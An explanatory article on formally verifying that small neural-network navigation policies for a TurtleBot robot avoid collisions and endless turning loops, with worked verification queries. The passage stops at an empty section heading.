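# Verifying that mapless robot navigation policies avoid collisions and endless loops

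## The robot, its learned policy and the question put to a verifier

Mapless navigation means steering a robot to a target without a map of the surroundings. The robot receives the target's position relative to its own and has distance sensors, usually a lidar, which measures how far away the nearest object is along each of several laser beams. Engineers commonly train a neural network, called the policy, to turn these few numbers into the next movement. Such policies can reach the target in nearly all simulated runs and still, for some combination of readings, drive into an obstacle straight ahead or turn left and right in place forever. Formal verification aims to determine by proof whether any such combination exists.

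### What a robot without a map has to go on

Researchers call the problem partially observable because the readings at any moment do not determine the state of the world. If the lidar reaches one metre, a robot facing an open corridor gets the same readings as one facing a dead end two metres deep. The beams also leave gaps. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies the same task, gives the example of an obstacle that the robot cannot detect because it stands between two beams. With beams 30° apart, the gap between neighbours is about 52 cm wide at a distance of one metre and still about 10 cm at 20 cm, enough to miss a table leg.

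The robot also needs a source for the target's relative position. *IPAPRec* (2021) assumes that a localisation technique supplies it, such as one based on Wi-Fi signals or a sound source. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Automatic Curriculum Learning for Mapless Navigation* (2022) criticises earlier work for that assumption because the positions of goal and robot are expensive to obtain outside a simulator. So a "mapless" robot has no floor plan but still receives its goal's relative position.

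Deep reinforcement learning suits this situation because it needs neither a floor plan nor recorded examples of good driving. The network drives a simulated robot and receives a numerical reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of rewards. *IPAPRec* uses a typical reward, with a fixed amount for reaching the goal, another for a crash, and at every other step an amount proportional to the robot's progress toward the goal. A policy that crashes only in one rare configuration has almost the same expected sum as one that never crashes, so training may not remove the flaw, and a high success rate does not rule it out.

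### The TurtleBot 3 policy

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied an off-the-shelf verifier to policies of this kind in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. Their robot was the TurtleBot 3, a fairly cheap research platform measuring 138 by 178 by 192 millimetres. Its lidar scans the full circle out to 3.5 metres, but the study used only seven beams, spaced 30° apart across the 180° in front of the robot, each with a range of one metre. The policy has no readings from behind, but this matters less because it cannot drive the robot backwards.

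Two more inputs give the angle and distance to the target. Amir and colleagues scaled all nine inputs to lie between 0 and 1. No lidar reading falls below 0.135, because the lidar sits in the middle of the robot and the robot's body takes up the first 13.5 cm.

The nine numbers pass through two hidden layers of 16 units each. Every unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive results unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output layer then produces three scores, one each for moving forward 5 cm, turning left by 30° and turning right by 30°, and the robot performs the action with the highest score. The TurtleBot accepts continuous speeds, but the study limited it to these three moves. Some of the training algorithms produce policies that choose actions at random according to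 learned probabilities. Amir and colleagues treated these policies as deterministic too, so the same nine numbers always lead to the same action.

The network is very small, with 32 ReLUs and 483 weights and biases. Earlier work on the same robot by Marchesini and Farinelli used 64 units per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues reduced both to make verification faster and more straightforward, and reported similar performance. Their findings therefore apply most directly to networks deliberately kept small.

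### A verification query, worked by hand

Nine inputs are too many to test exhaustively. A grid with 100 values per input has 10¹⁸ points, which would take about 32 years to check at a billion points per second. Even then, a bad input could lie between two neighbouring points.

A verifier checks the whole range of inputs at once. Its query consists of the network N, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and it searches for an input x that meets P while the output N(x) meets Q. By convention, Q describes the *bad* behaviour. If the verifier finds such an input, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") together with the input, which means that the policy violates the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds, at least as the query encodes it.

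Take a toy network with two inputs, a and b, the readings of a left beam and a right beam in metres. It has two hidden units and one output, a score for turning:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The output is the absolute difference between the two readings, so the right answers are easy to see in advance. Let P be the condition that both readings lie between 0.2 and 1.

Suppose the designer wants the score to stay below 0.5. The bad behaviour, Q, is then y ≥ 0.5. A verifier might try a = 1 and b = 0.3, which gives h₁ = ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and h₂ = ReLU(−0.7) = 0, so y = 0.7. The input satisfies P and the output satisfies Q, and one such example is enough to make the answer SAT.

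Now suppose the designer only wants the score to stay below 1, so that Q becomes y ≥ 1. No number of examples can prove that no input satisfies Q. Bounding each hidden unit separately doesn't prove it either. Neither a − b nor b − a can exceed 0.8, so neither unit can exceed 0.8, and their sum cannot exceed 1.6. This bound is too loose to rule out y ≥ 1 because it lets both units reach their maximum together, which would require a to be both larger and smaller than b.

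Splitting into cases removes the slack. If a ≥ b, then h₁ is a − b and h₂ is 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a < b, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is b − a, so y is again at most 0.8. The two cases cover every allowed input and both contradict y ≥ 1, so the answer is UNSAT.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns the correct one of these two answers. Amir and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its current form. Marabou automates the procedure just shown. The weighted sums, P and Q enter as linear equations and inequalities, and each ReLU enters as a choice between two linear cases, active (the output equals the input) and inactive (the output is 0). Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the problem is purely linear, and the standard simplex method can decide it. Marabou pushes bounds through the network layer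 by layer, which often leaves only one possible case for a ReLU. For the remaining ReLUs it tries one case at a time, backtracking when a choice leads to a contradiction. With n ReLUs there may be as many as 2ⁿ combinations to check, about 4.3 billion for the TurtleBot network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the procedure Marabou grew from, proved the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

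A verifier may not have to check every combination of ReLU states. In the toy example two ReLUs allow four combinations, but one split was enough because fixing the state of h₁ also fixed that of h₂. Katz and colleagues found the same effect in larger networks and proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. The computation still grows quickly when a question spans several decisions, because the query must contain one copy of the network per decision. The TurtleBot takes twelve successive turns to complete a full circle, so a query covering them contains 384 ReLUs.

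A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer, because it only requires running the network on the returned input. The evidence for UNSAT is the whole tree of cases, with a small linear contradiction at the end of each branch (in the toy example, "y is at least 1" contradicts "y is at most 0.8" in both branches). *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

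Many verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can invalidate a proof. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note that even leading tools occasionally return wrong results. Their verifier, which builds on Marabou, writes out its UNSAT proofs for an independent checker. Over 99% of the proofs passed, and for the one query with a wrong result, the checking identified the steps that might have caused it. Amir and colleagues do not report such proofs, so their UNSAT answers depend on Marabou's arithmetic, although anyone can replay their SAT answers.

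### Safety, liveness and the missing map

The properties we want to prove about a robot fall into two classes. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as the robot driving into an obstacle. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its target. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has an operator for each, "always" and "eventually". The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, February 2026) illustrates both with an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy and must eventually visit the break room.

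One recorded crash refutes a safety property, but no finite recording is enough on its own to refute a liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived after ten minutes may arrive in the eleventh. Refuting a liveness property requires showing that the robot is trapped, for example because it has returned to an earlier situation and, being deterministic, must repeat itself.

The lack of a map matters little when the question is about a single decision. Amir and colleagues reason that a robot in an unknown arena may meet any arrangement of obstacles, and so any combination of readings. P can then simply give a range for each input. For a collision query, the verifier checks whether the policy ever scores "forward" highest when an obstacle is too close ahead and the robot has a free direction to turn to.

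Verifying that the robot reaches the target requires checking a sequence of decisions, but after the robot moves forward 5 cm, its new readings depend on the shape of the arena, which the nine inputs do not determine. If the query left the new readings unconstrained, they could describe walls that vanish and reappear between steps or completely enclose the target, and the verifier would return SAT for reasons unrelated to the policy. Writing a particular floor plan into the query would limit the proof to that floor plan.

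Amir and colleagues settled for a weaker property, that the robot never gets stuck turning on the spot. Turning leaves the robot's position unchanged, so most of its readings simply shift by one beam, which a query can express without a map. A robot whose policy satisfies this property can still circle the same block of furniture forever and never arrive.

### Where such checks stand in 2026

Manganaris and colleagues define the general problem more ambitiously, as proving that every trajectory a learned controller produces from a given set of starting states in a given environment meets a specification. They sort existing methods mainly by how rich a specification each can handle, and the methods that handle richer specifications are slower.

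Methods that divide the continuous world into a finite number of states can handle almost any temporal specification, including tasks that must recur forever. But the number of states explodes, and Manganaris and colleagues think it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that such a model is faithful. Reachability methods compute a set containing every state the robot could reach and compare it with the unsafe region. They scale better but mostly cover specifications of the form "get here, avoid that". The versions that propagate whole sets of states need accurate, deterministic models of the system and have succeeded mostly in small simulated domains such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Certificate methods scale best, but they prove little beyond the robot staying within a safe region or settling at a goal, which they do by finding a function whose values along a trajectory guarantee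 it.

The TurtleBot queries fit none of these groups well, and the survey does not cite the study. The queries concern one decision or a short run of turns instead of a whole trajectory. They can therefore be used without a map or a model of how the robot moves, but for the same reason an UNSAT answer gives no information about where the robot will be ten seconds later.

According to the survey, many current tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. The strongest robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun. The TurtleBot policy, with its 32 ReLUs, is among the easier networks for these tools to handle. Partial observability is also an open problem. Manganaris and colleagues found a few works on specifications for partially observable systems and a few on specifications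 for systems with randomness, but none that handled both. A real robot with a noisy lidar and no map has to cope with both.

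## Collision avoidance as a question about one decision

A single decision of the TurtleBot policy can cause a collision only if it is the 5 cm move forward, because both turns leave the robot in place. Amir and colleagues therefore wrote three verification queries about that move.

### The three queries

Number the lidar readings d₁ to d₇ from left to right, so that d₄ belongs to the beam pointing straight ahead, and d₃ and d₅ to the beams 30° to its left and right. Let t be the distance to the target, and let F, L and R be the network's scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The queries differ only in which beam meets the obstacle:

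- obstacle ahead: d₄
- obstacle 30° to the left: d₃
- obstacle 30° to the right: d₅

The condition P on the inputs then requires the blocked beam to read between 0.135 and 0.185, each of the other six beams to read between 0.2 and 1, and t to be at least 0.2. The target may lie in any direction. The condition Q on the outputs is F > L and F > R, so the robot moves forward. Amir and colleagues also used a slack margin, an amount by which F must exceed L and R for the result to count as a violation.

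The lidar bounds are in metres. The smallest, 0.135, is the radius around the lidar that the encoding reserves for the robot's body. A forward step covers 0.05, so a step toward an obstacle at 0.185 or less brings it to the edge of that radius or inside it. A beam that reads 0.2 or more marks a free direction. If the robot turns toward it and takes a step, the obstacle is still at least 0.15 from the lidar, which is 0.015 outside the reserved radius. The bound on t excludes situations in which the robot has already arrived and does not need to move.

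The reserved radius leaves a margin around the robot. On a robot 138 mm long and 178 mm wide, with the lidar in the middle, the front edge is 6.9 cm from the lidar, the sides 8.9 cm and the corners 11.3 cm. A robot that steps forward from a reading of 0.185 therefore stops with its front edge 6.6 cm short of the obstacle. In the queries, a collision means coming too close. Actual contact straight ahead would take one or two more steps, so someone who replays a SAT answer on a real robot may see no crash after the first step.

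ROBOTIS, which makes the TurtleBot 3, lists a minimum distance of 12 cm for the LDS-01 lidar used with that robot, and an accuracy of ±15 mm below half a metre. That error is as large as the gap between "blocked" (0.185) and "free" (0.2), so an object 19 cm away can produce a reading on either side of the gap.

### Why one decision is enough

The query has to describe situations in which moving forward is indisputably wrong. If every direction were blocked, the right action would be debatable, but the query leaves six beams free, so the robot can turn on the spot and leave another way. Turning is safe because the robot's corners sweep a circle of radius 11.3 cm and no reading in the query is below 13.5 cm, so a turn cannot hit anything that a beam has detected. A later decision cannot correct the step forward, because the robot is already too close to the obstacle when it makes the next one.

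This would be a very basic requirement for a human driver. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, justify using such simple rules by arguing that well-trained policies break even these.

A proof about one decision can also cover whole runs, because every run is a sequence of decisions, each made from some set of readings. If no possible readings make the policy collide in one step, then no run contains a collision, regardless of its length or the building's layout. This holds only if the queries cover every way of colliding.

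Corsi and colleagues built a small simulated world, Jumping World, in which a handful of properties are enough to rule out collisions. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, up, down, left or right, and four sensors detect whether each neighbouring cell holds an obstacle. The agent can never collide if it never moves toward a cell its sensors mark as occupied. The same study also covers mapless navigation, where the researchers aim only to prove a policy safe with respect to a finite list of requirements, which does not cover all possible collisions.

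### What each answer covers

An UNSAT answer to the query for an obstacle ahead covers every combination of the nine input values within the bounds. The obstacle may be anywhere from 13.5 to 18.5 cm away, the other six readings may vary independently between 0.2 and 1, and the target may be in any direction. The answer holds in any building, because the query doesn't include a building's layout.

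The same freedom makes a SAT answer harder to interpret. Because the verifier can set each reading independently of its neighbours, it can return a counterexample such as 1, 0.2, 1, 0.15, 1, 0.2, 1. Neighbouring readings along a wall change smoothly, and a robot in an ordinary office might drive for years without meeting near and far objects that alternate like this. A designer might reasonably question whether to reject a policy for failing in such a case.

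Amir and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that any combination of readings can occur in an unknown arena, and this is true for any single moment. For any seven distances, we can put a thin post on each beam at the chosen distance, leaving out the post where the reading is 1, and the lidar will return exactly those seven numbers. Even at the closest distance allowed, 13.5 cm, neighbouring beams are 7 cm apart, so posts a centimetre thick do not block each other's beams. So every combination of readings within the bounds is possible, but some are very unlikely, and a SAT answer does not show how unlikely. Corsi and colleagues make the same criticism of SAT answers in general, since a single counterexample does not show whether the policy breaks the rule almost always or only in extremely rare cases.

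Allowing improbable readings does not weaken an UNSAT result, because the proof covers the probable readings too. However, a policy that fails only at improbable readings will not pass verification. This can be avoided by including the surroundings in the problem. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds a mathematical model of how the lidar forms its image, and its solver discards candidate solutions that conflict with that model or with the robot's dynamics. Such a model has to contain the positions of the obstacles, which a mapless robot does not have.

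Real sensors also produce readings that do not match the room. In *Case Study* (2019), an experiment with an autonomous racing car, reflective surfaces deflected some of the laser rays, and a deflected ray looked as if there were no obstacle in its direction. This supports the decision to allow any reading, since even a simple corridor can yield odd combinations. It also limits what an UNSAT answer guarantees. If the beam pointing at a mirror reads 1, the situation lies outside all three queries, so the policy may drive into the mirror even if every query returns UNSAT.

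### Situations the three queries leave out

The three queries cover situations in which one of the three middle beams is blocked and everything else is free. They do not always cover a plain wall. The following example is calculated from the bounds above, not taken from the study.

Suppose the robot faces a flat wall squarely from 22 cm away. The beams at 30° meet the wall at 22 / cos 30° = 25.4 cm, all seven readings count as free, and the robot may move forward. After that step the wall is 17 cm away and the beam ahead is blocked. The beams at 30° now read 19.6 cm, which is below 20 cm, so P does not hold and none of the three queries applies. If the policy moves forward again, the wall ends up 12 cm from the lidar, inside the reserved radius. This can happen even if the verifier returned UNSAT for all three queries. The queries also don't apply at any other distance below 17.3 cm from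 a wall that the robot faces squarely.

Multiple near readings are common. If the other six readings were drawn uniformly at random between 0.135 and 1, at least one would fall below 0.2 in about 37% of draws. In real rooms the share is probably higher close to an obstacle, because most obstacles are wide enough for more than one beam to hit.

The encoding can also miss obstacles between the beams, because the sensor readings themselves don't register them. The figures here are again calculated from the robot's published dimensions. A post 1 cm thick, standing 18.5 cm from the lidar and 15° to the left of the centre line, is midway between the beam straight ahead and the beam 30° to the left, and neither touches it. The post is 18.5 × sin 15° ≈ 4.8 cm to the side of the centre line. The robot extends 8.9 cm to each side, so the post is in its path.

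All seven readings can be 1 at this point, and the three queries allow the policy to choose forward. After one step, the post is 12.9 cm ahead and about 20° to the left, still between the beams. After the second, it is less than 8 cm ahead and at 31°, almost in line with the left beam, but only 9.2 cm from the lidar, which is below the sensor's minimum distance. The robot hits the post on the third step. No change to the policy's weights could remove this failure without making the robot overly cautious in open space, because the readings in front of the post are the same as in an empty hall.

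More beams narrow the gap between them. Corsi and colleagues used 15 beams about 13° apart in their mapless task, but at 18.5 cm a post up to roughly 4 cm thick can still stand undetected midway between two beams, compared with 9.6 cm for 30° spacing. Their network takes 17 inputs and has 64 units in each hidden layer, four times as many ReLUs as the TurtleBot policy, so the finer view leads to larger verification problems. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that, for its own seven-beam robot, even a policy that meets every listed requirement is not guaranteed to be safe in every configuration.

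Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) draw the boundaries of P differently in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for a "do not move forward" property on a robot with five beams. From the robot's top speed, they find that any distance above 0.05 on their scale prevents a collision in the next step. In P, the middle beam reads between 0 and 0.05, its two neighbours between 0.03 and 0.08, and the two outermost beams between 0.95 and 1. The goal may be anywhere. The property requires the forward score to stay below the other two. It describes an obstacle wide enough for three beams, with almost entirely open space on both sides. Unlike the TurtleBot queries, it covers some wide obstacles, but it leaves out narrow ones and any wide obstacle with something at middle distance beside it.

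The two encodings express nearly the same rule of thumb, but each misses cases the other catches. Marzari and colleagues conclude that writing an exhaustive list of properties by hand is impractical when a robot moves among changing obstacles, and note that earlier work used only three to five. Writing properties by hand also requires exact knowledge of the robot's size and speed and of the obstacles it will meet.

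Their alternative, called CROP, generates the properties during training. Whenever the simulated robot does something that a cost signal marks as unsafe, CROP draws a small box around the readings just before the event and forbids the action that led to it. It merges boxes that describe similar situations, and the training algorithm penalizes the policy for choosing forbidden actions inside them. Building the boxes doesn't require knowing the robot's dimensions. But they can only describe mistakes the robot has already made in simulation, and CROP discards them at the start of every episode to keep the collection small. CROP makes the properties used in training more relevant, but a designer who wants a proof still has to decide which properties the finished policy must satisfy.

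### When the robot chooses its own speed

The TurtleBot queries depend on the fixed step of 5 cm. The robot in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the same seven beams, but it can move and turn at the same time, at any speed and any rate of turning. Its network outputs a speed v and a turning value w instead of three scores. In the closely related set-up of Corsi and colleagues, both outputs lie between −1 and 1.

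"Moving forward" is now a matter of degree, so the safe distance has to depend on v. The study writes five properties, M1 to M5, around one inequality. With d for the reading of the beam concerned, a violation requires

d − 0.17 < 0.015 · v

The left side is the free space in front of the robot after subtracting 0.17 for its body, and the right side is the distance it covers in one decision. The robot breaks the property if that distance is greater than the free space. For the side beams, the robot breaks the property only if it is also turning toward the obstacle.

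| Property | Obstacle | Beam | Turning value needed for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | in front | straight ahead | any |
| M2 | on the left | 60° left | w < −0.2 |
| M3 | slightly left | 30° left | w < −0.15 |
| M4 | on the right | 60° right | w > 0.2 |
| M5 | slightly right | 30° right | w > 0.15 |

When the reading straight ahead is 0.18, the free space is 0.01. At v = 0.8 the robot would cover 0.012, which violates M1, but at v = 0.5 it would cover only 0.0075, which does not. The TurtleBot query counts every forward move from that reading as an error. At full speed, both encodings put the danger threshold at 0.185. The 2024 robot keeps a wider distance and takes a shorter step (0.17 + 0.015) than the TurtleBot (0.135 + 0.05).

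The new inequality relates an input to an output, whereas the TurtleBot queries constrain inputs and outputs separately. A verifier such as Marabou can still handle it, because 0.17 and 0.015 are constants and the inequality is linear in d and v. The robot's exact path would be harder to handle, because a robot that moves and turns at the same time follows an arc whose shape depends on sines and cosines of the turning angle. M2 to M5 replace the arc with a straight advance toward the beam and a threshold on w.

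M1 to M5 close the gap at the flat wall because each property constrains a single beam and leaves the others free. M1 therefore applies at 17 cm from a wall whatever the beams at 30° read. The designer no longer has to guarantee a free direction, because the robot can satisfy all five properties by stopping whenever its readings are at least 0.17. At a reading of 0.16, however, the free space is −0.01, which is less than 0, so even a stationary robot violates M1. To comply, it would have to reverse at two thirds of full speed or more. Unless the allowed inputs exclude such readings, some SAT answers will therefore describe a robot that is not moving.

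The new set also omits a case that the older one covers. Suppose an object stands 15 cm away and 30° to the left while the robot drives straight ahead. Its sideways distance is 7.5 cm, less than the TurtleBot's half-width of 8.9 cm, so a robot of that width would clip it. The TurtleBot query for an obstacle on the left rules out this move. M3 does not, because the robot is not turning left (w = 0), and M1 does not, because the beam straight ahead is clear. To cover both the wall and this side collision, a designer would need to add the older side queries, rewritten for continuous speeds, to the five new ones. The combined list would still miss the post between the beams.

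*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses its properties to decide when the policy needs an active shield, a component that can replace the policy's action. For the mapless task, the study skipped checking with a complete verifier to save time, so its claims about where a policy satisfies M1 to M5 come from a sampling method with probabilistic guarantees.

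## Endless turning as a question about several decisions

A policy that always turns right passes every collision query for the TurtleBot because it never moves forward, but it also never reaches a target. Amir and colleagues therefore wrote further queries that check whether the robot can turn on the spot forever in one of two patterns. In an alternating loop, the robot keeps switching between right and left turns. In a full cycle, it keeps turning in the same direction, returning to its starting heading after every twelve 30° turns.

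### How a finite check can cover an endless run

The TurtleBot policy is deterministic and has no memory, so its action depends only on its nine current inputs. If the robot turns on the spot and returns to an earlier heading, the beams hit the same objects and the target is in the same direction at the same distance. All nine inputs then match their earlier values, so the policy repeats the same sequence of turns forever. A verifier therefore only has to examine one round of the loop.

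The argument requires the robot to return to the same position and heading, because equal inputs at different positions can lead to different next inputs. For example, two doorways may be the same distance from the target and have identical walls within a metre of the robot. The robot gets the same nine numbers at both and drives forward, but one leads to a corridor and the other to a cupboard, so its next inputs differ and its behaviour need not repeat. This problem cannot arise when the robot only turns, because its position never changes.

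The argument also assumes that nothing around the robot moves. A person walking past changes its sensor readings and may free it, so a loop that a verifier finds is guaranteed to continue only while the surroundings stay the same.

The turns must also be exact. If right turns measure 30° and left turns 29°, each right-left pair shifts the heading by 1°, and after thirty pairs the robot faces 30° away from its original direction. The policy may move the robot forward at one of the headings in between.

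Sensor noise undermines the argument more directly, because a lidar with an error of up to 15 mm rarely returns the same seven readings twice. A real robot stays in the loop only if the turning action scores far enough above the others that such errors don't change the choice.

A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one decision to the next, so the same nine inputs can lead to different actions. Returning to the same heading therefore proves a loop only if the internal state has returned too. Such a robot could even turn forever while its internal state never repeats, and a check for exact repetition would miss that loop. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a faster way to check recurrent policies, including some for navigation on a grid. The method estimated violation rates of about 1% on a 4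 × 4 grid and about 13% on an 8 × 8 grid in milliseconds, while the comparison method needed more than 18 minutes on the larger grid. These rates estimate how often a policy breaks a property, so a low rate does not prove that no loop exists.

An endless loop that is possible can still be unlikely if the policy chooses its actions at random. If such a policy moves forward with a probability of only 1% at each heading of a loop, the chance that it is still turning after 500 decisions is below 1%. Amir and colleagues, who treated such policies as deterministic, acknowledge that their method then detects only that a violation is possible, not how likely it is.

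### The sliding window

To rule out walls that move between decisions, the query needs equations that connect the inputs before a turn with the inputs after it.

A right turn of 30° points the middle beam where the beam 30° to its right pointed before. Every other beam also takes over the direction of its right-hand neighbour, except the rightmost one, which now points somewhere new. If the readings were

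0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1

then after a right turn they are

0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1, and one new value.

Write d₁ to d₇ for the readings from left to right, t for the distance to the target and θ for its angle, which the encoding measures as a share of the full circle. A prime marks the value after the turn. For a right turn:

- dᵢ′ = dᵢ₊₁ for i = 1 to 6
- d₇′ is free
- t′ = t
- θ′ = θ + 1/12, or θ − 1/12 if the encoding counts angles the other way round

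The last equation holds because 30° is a twelfth of 360°. A left turn shifts the readings the other way, so d₁′ is the free one. Amir and colleagues call this a sliding window. The robot views its surroundings through a window seven readings wide, and each turn moves the window by one reading.

This works only because the angle between neighboring beams equals the angle of one turn, which the researchers chose deliberately. With 20° turns and beams 30° apart, a single turn would point all seven beams in new directions, and a full cycle would take 18 turns and involve 36 directions instead of 12. Amir and colleagues stress that the matching angles only simplify the query. A robot can get trapped in the same way with other angles.

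The study's appendix prints the shift for the alternating loop with a different index, equating each reading with its neighbour's reading at the same decision, whereas the equation above uses the neighbour's reading one decision earlier. Taken literally, the printed version would force all seven readings at the first decision to be equal and leave the readings at the second decision unconnected to them. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it contradicts both the geometry and the study's own diagram of the full cycle, which equates the second beam's reading at the first decision with the first beam's reading at the second. Counting variables would not expose the error, because both versions remove the same number of free inputs. Amir and colleagues refer readers to the code published with the study for the exact encodings, and that code is the better source of the equation for anyone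 rerunning the queries.

### Right, then left

The alternating loop takes two decisions, so the query contains two copies of the network, with 64 ReLUs in total. P keeps all the lidar readings and the target distance between 0.2 and 1 at both decisions, lets θ take any value between 0 and 1, and adds the sliding-window equations for a right turn. Q requires the policy to turn right at the first decision and left at the second:

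- R > F and R > L
- L′ > F′ and L′ > R′

The query needs no equation for the robot's return to the start, because the left turn restores its original heading and the repetition argument then applies. A single query also covers loops that begin with a left turn, because left, right, left, right is the same loop entered one decision later.

Two copies of the network have 18 inputs. The sliding window fixes six of them, and the equations for t and θ fix one each, which leaves 10 free. Counting from the robot's surroundings also gives 10, since the two decisions involve eight directions, one target distance and one target angle.

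Amir and colleagues also required each turning score to exceed the other scores by a slack margin. To set this margin, they collected about 4,000 decisions for each training algorithm and measured the gap between the best and second-best scores. For a collision query, they used the 75th percentile of these gaps. For a loop query, they divided that value by the number of decisions, because each additional decision already adds constraints. For policies trained with DDQN, one of the study's three training algorithms, the margin is 0.042 for a collision, 0.021 for an alternating loop and 0.0035 for a full cycle.

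The margin makes a SAT answer more credible, since a loop is more likely to survive noisy readings if each turn clearly outscores the other actions. But it weakens an UNSAT answer, which then rules out only loops in which every turn leads by at least the margin. The robot follows the highest score however small its lead, so it could still loop through turns that lead by less.

### A loop worked by hand

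A robot with three beams is enough to show an alternating loop. Let the beams point 30° to the left, straight ahead and 30° to the right, with readings a, b and c in metres between 0.2 and 1. Leave the target out, and give the policy these scores:

- F = b
- L = 1 − c
- R = 1 − a

The rule sounds reasonable. The robot turns away from the side with the closer obstacle, unless the way ahead is open enough that moving forward is better.

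If an object is now 0.3 m away on the left beam and the other two beams read 0.6, the right turn brings a new direction into view, with a second object also 0.3 m away.

| Heading | Left beam | Middle beam | Right beam | F | L | R | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | turn right |
| After the right turn | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | turn left |

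The left turn restores the first row, so the robot turns back and forth forever in front of a gap it could drive through. The gap between the two objects is 42 cm, more than twice the TurtleBot's width.

The query for this robot has four unknowns, a, b, c and the new reading e. The policy turns right at the first decision if a + b < 1 and a < c. At the second decision the three beams read b, c and e, so the policy turns left if c + e < 1 and e < b. Any four readings that satisfy these inequalities produce the loop, so it occurs across a range of surroundings.

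Raising the forward score removes the loop but may cause a collision. With F = b + 0.6, the policy would turn right only if a + b < 0.4. This is impossible because both readings are at least 0.2, so the loop query returns UNSAT. For the same reason, the policy never turns, and it drives straight into the nearest wall. A designer therefore needs both kinds of query, because a policy can pass the loop queries by never turning and the collision queries by never moving.

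### Twelve turns in the same direction

A full-cycle query contains twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs and 108 inputs in total. Amir and colleagues wrote one query for right cycles and one for left cycles. In the right-cycle query, Q requires R to be the highest score in all twelve copies.

The twelve copies together have only 14 free inputs, one for each of the twelve directions around the robot plus the target's distance and its initial angle. If the directions are numbered clockwise from 1 to 12, starting with the leftmost beam, the seven beams initially point in directions 1 to 7. After j right turns, beam i points in direction i + j, wrapping back to 1 after 12.

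This count relies on beams returning to directions already measured. The sliding window links each copy only to the next, which alone would leave 18 independent readings and 20 free inputs. After the sixth turn, however, the rightmost beam points where the leftmost beam pointed at the start, so the two readings must be equal. From this turn on, no beam points in a new direction, which gives six more equations.

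The three-beam policy shows what happens without these equations. The policy turns right at every heading only if its left reading is always smaller than its right reading. The left and right beams are two directions apart, so the reading in direction 1 must be smaller than the one in direction 3, which must be smaller than the one in direction 5, and so on around to direction 11. The reading in direction 11 must also be smaller than the one in direction 1. No surroundings can satisfy all of these conditions, so the correct answer is UNSAT and the policy cannot turn in a full cycle.

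If the query left out the closing equations, a verifier could answer SAT and return readings that rise by 1 cm per direction, from 0.20 to 0.33 m. These readings would describe surroundings that can't exist, because the wall would spiral outward and be 12 cm farther away after one full turn.

Wu and colleagues give a general recipe for loop queries in Marabou. The query chains k copies of the policy, derives each copy's input from the previous input and action, and requires the first and last states to be equal. For the full cycle, the last state must be the one after the twelfth turn. The twelfth copy's input comes after only eleven turns, when the robot is still 30° short of its original heading. Setting that input equal to the first copy's would require the same target angle at two different headings, so the query would return UNSAT for any policy.

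### Where the target angle jumps from 1 to 0

The target angle θ runs from 0 to 1 around the robot, so 0 and 1 are the same direction. When a turn carries the target across this direction, θ should jump from one end of the scale to the other. The printed equations omit this jump. They change θ by exactly 1/12 per turn and keep every value between 0 and 1. If a right turn adds 1/12, a start at θ = 0.95 leads to 1.033, which P forbids, so the verifier never considers this case.

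The full-cycle query still covers every full cycle under this restriction, because each one has a starting point that satisfies P. Any of a cycle's twelve headings can serve as the start. The twelve values of θ lie 1/12 apart, so one of them always falls between 0 and 1/12. If the query starts there, the eleven increases that follow keep θ within the scale. For turns in the other direction, the start lies between 11/12 and 1.

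An alternating loop has only two headings, so if the jump in θ lies between them, the robot crosses it on every turn, whichever heading it starts from. The query as printed therefore leaves out every loop that crosses the jump, such as one in which θ goes from 0.95 to 0.033 and back. These loops account for a twelfth of all initial target directions. The query would return UNSAT for a policy whose only alternating loops are in that range.

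How much this matters depends on which direction the encoding assigns to 0. If 0 means straight ahead, the omitted loops are those in which the robot turns too far towards a target slightly to its right, then turns back because the target is now slightly to its left. An engineer would probably look there first for an alternating loop. If 0 means directly behind, the omitted loops require the policy to turn the longer way round at both headings, which seems less likely for a trained robot. But the network receives very different numbers on the two sides of the jump, so its behaviour on one side is weak evidence of its behaviour on the other.

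A second query would close the gap by replacing the equation for θ with θ′ = θ − 11/12 and keeping everything else the same, including the two copies and 64 ReLUs. The published code may already handle the jump this way, since the printed list of constraints is only a summary.

### Which endless runs the queries miss

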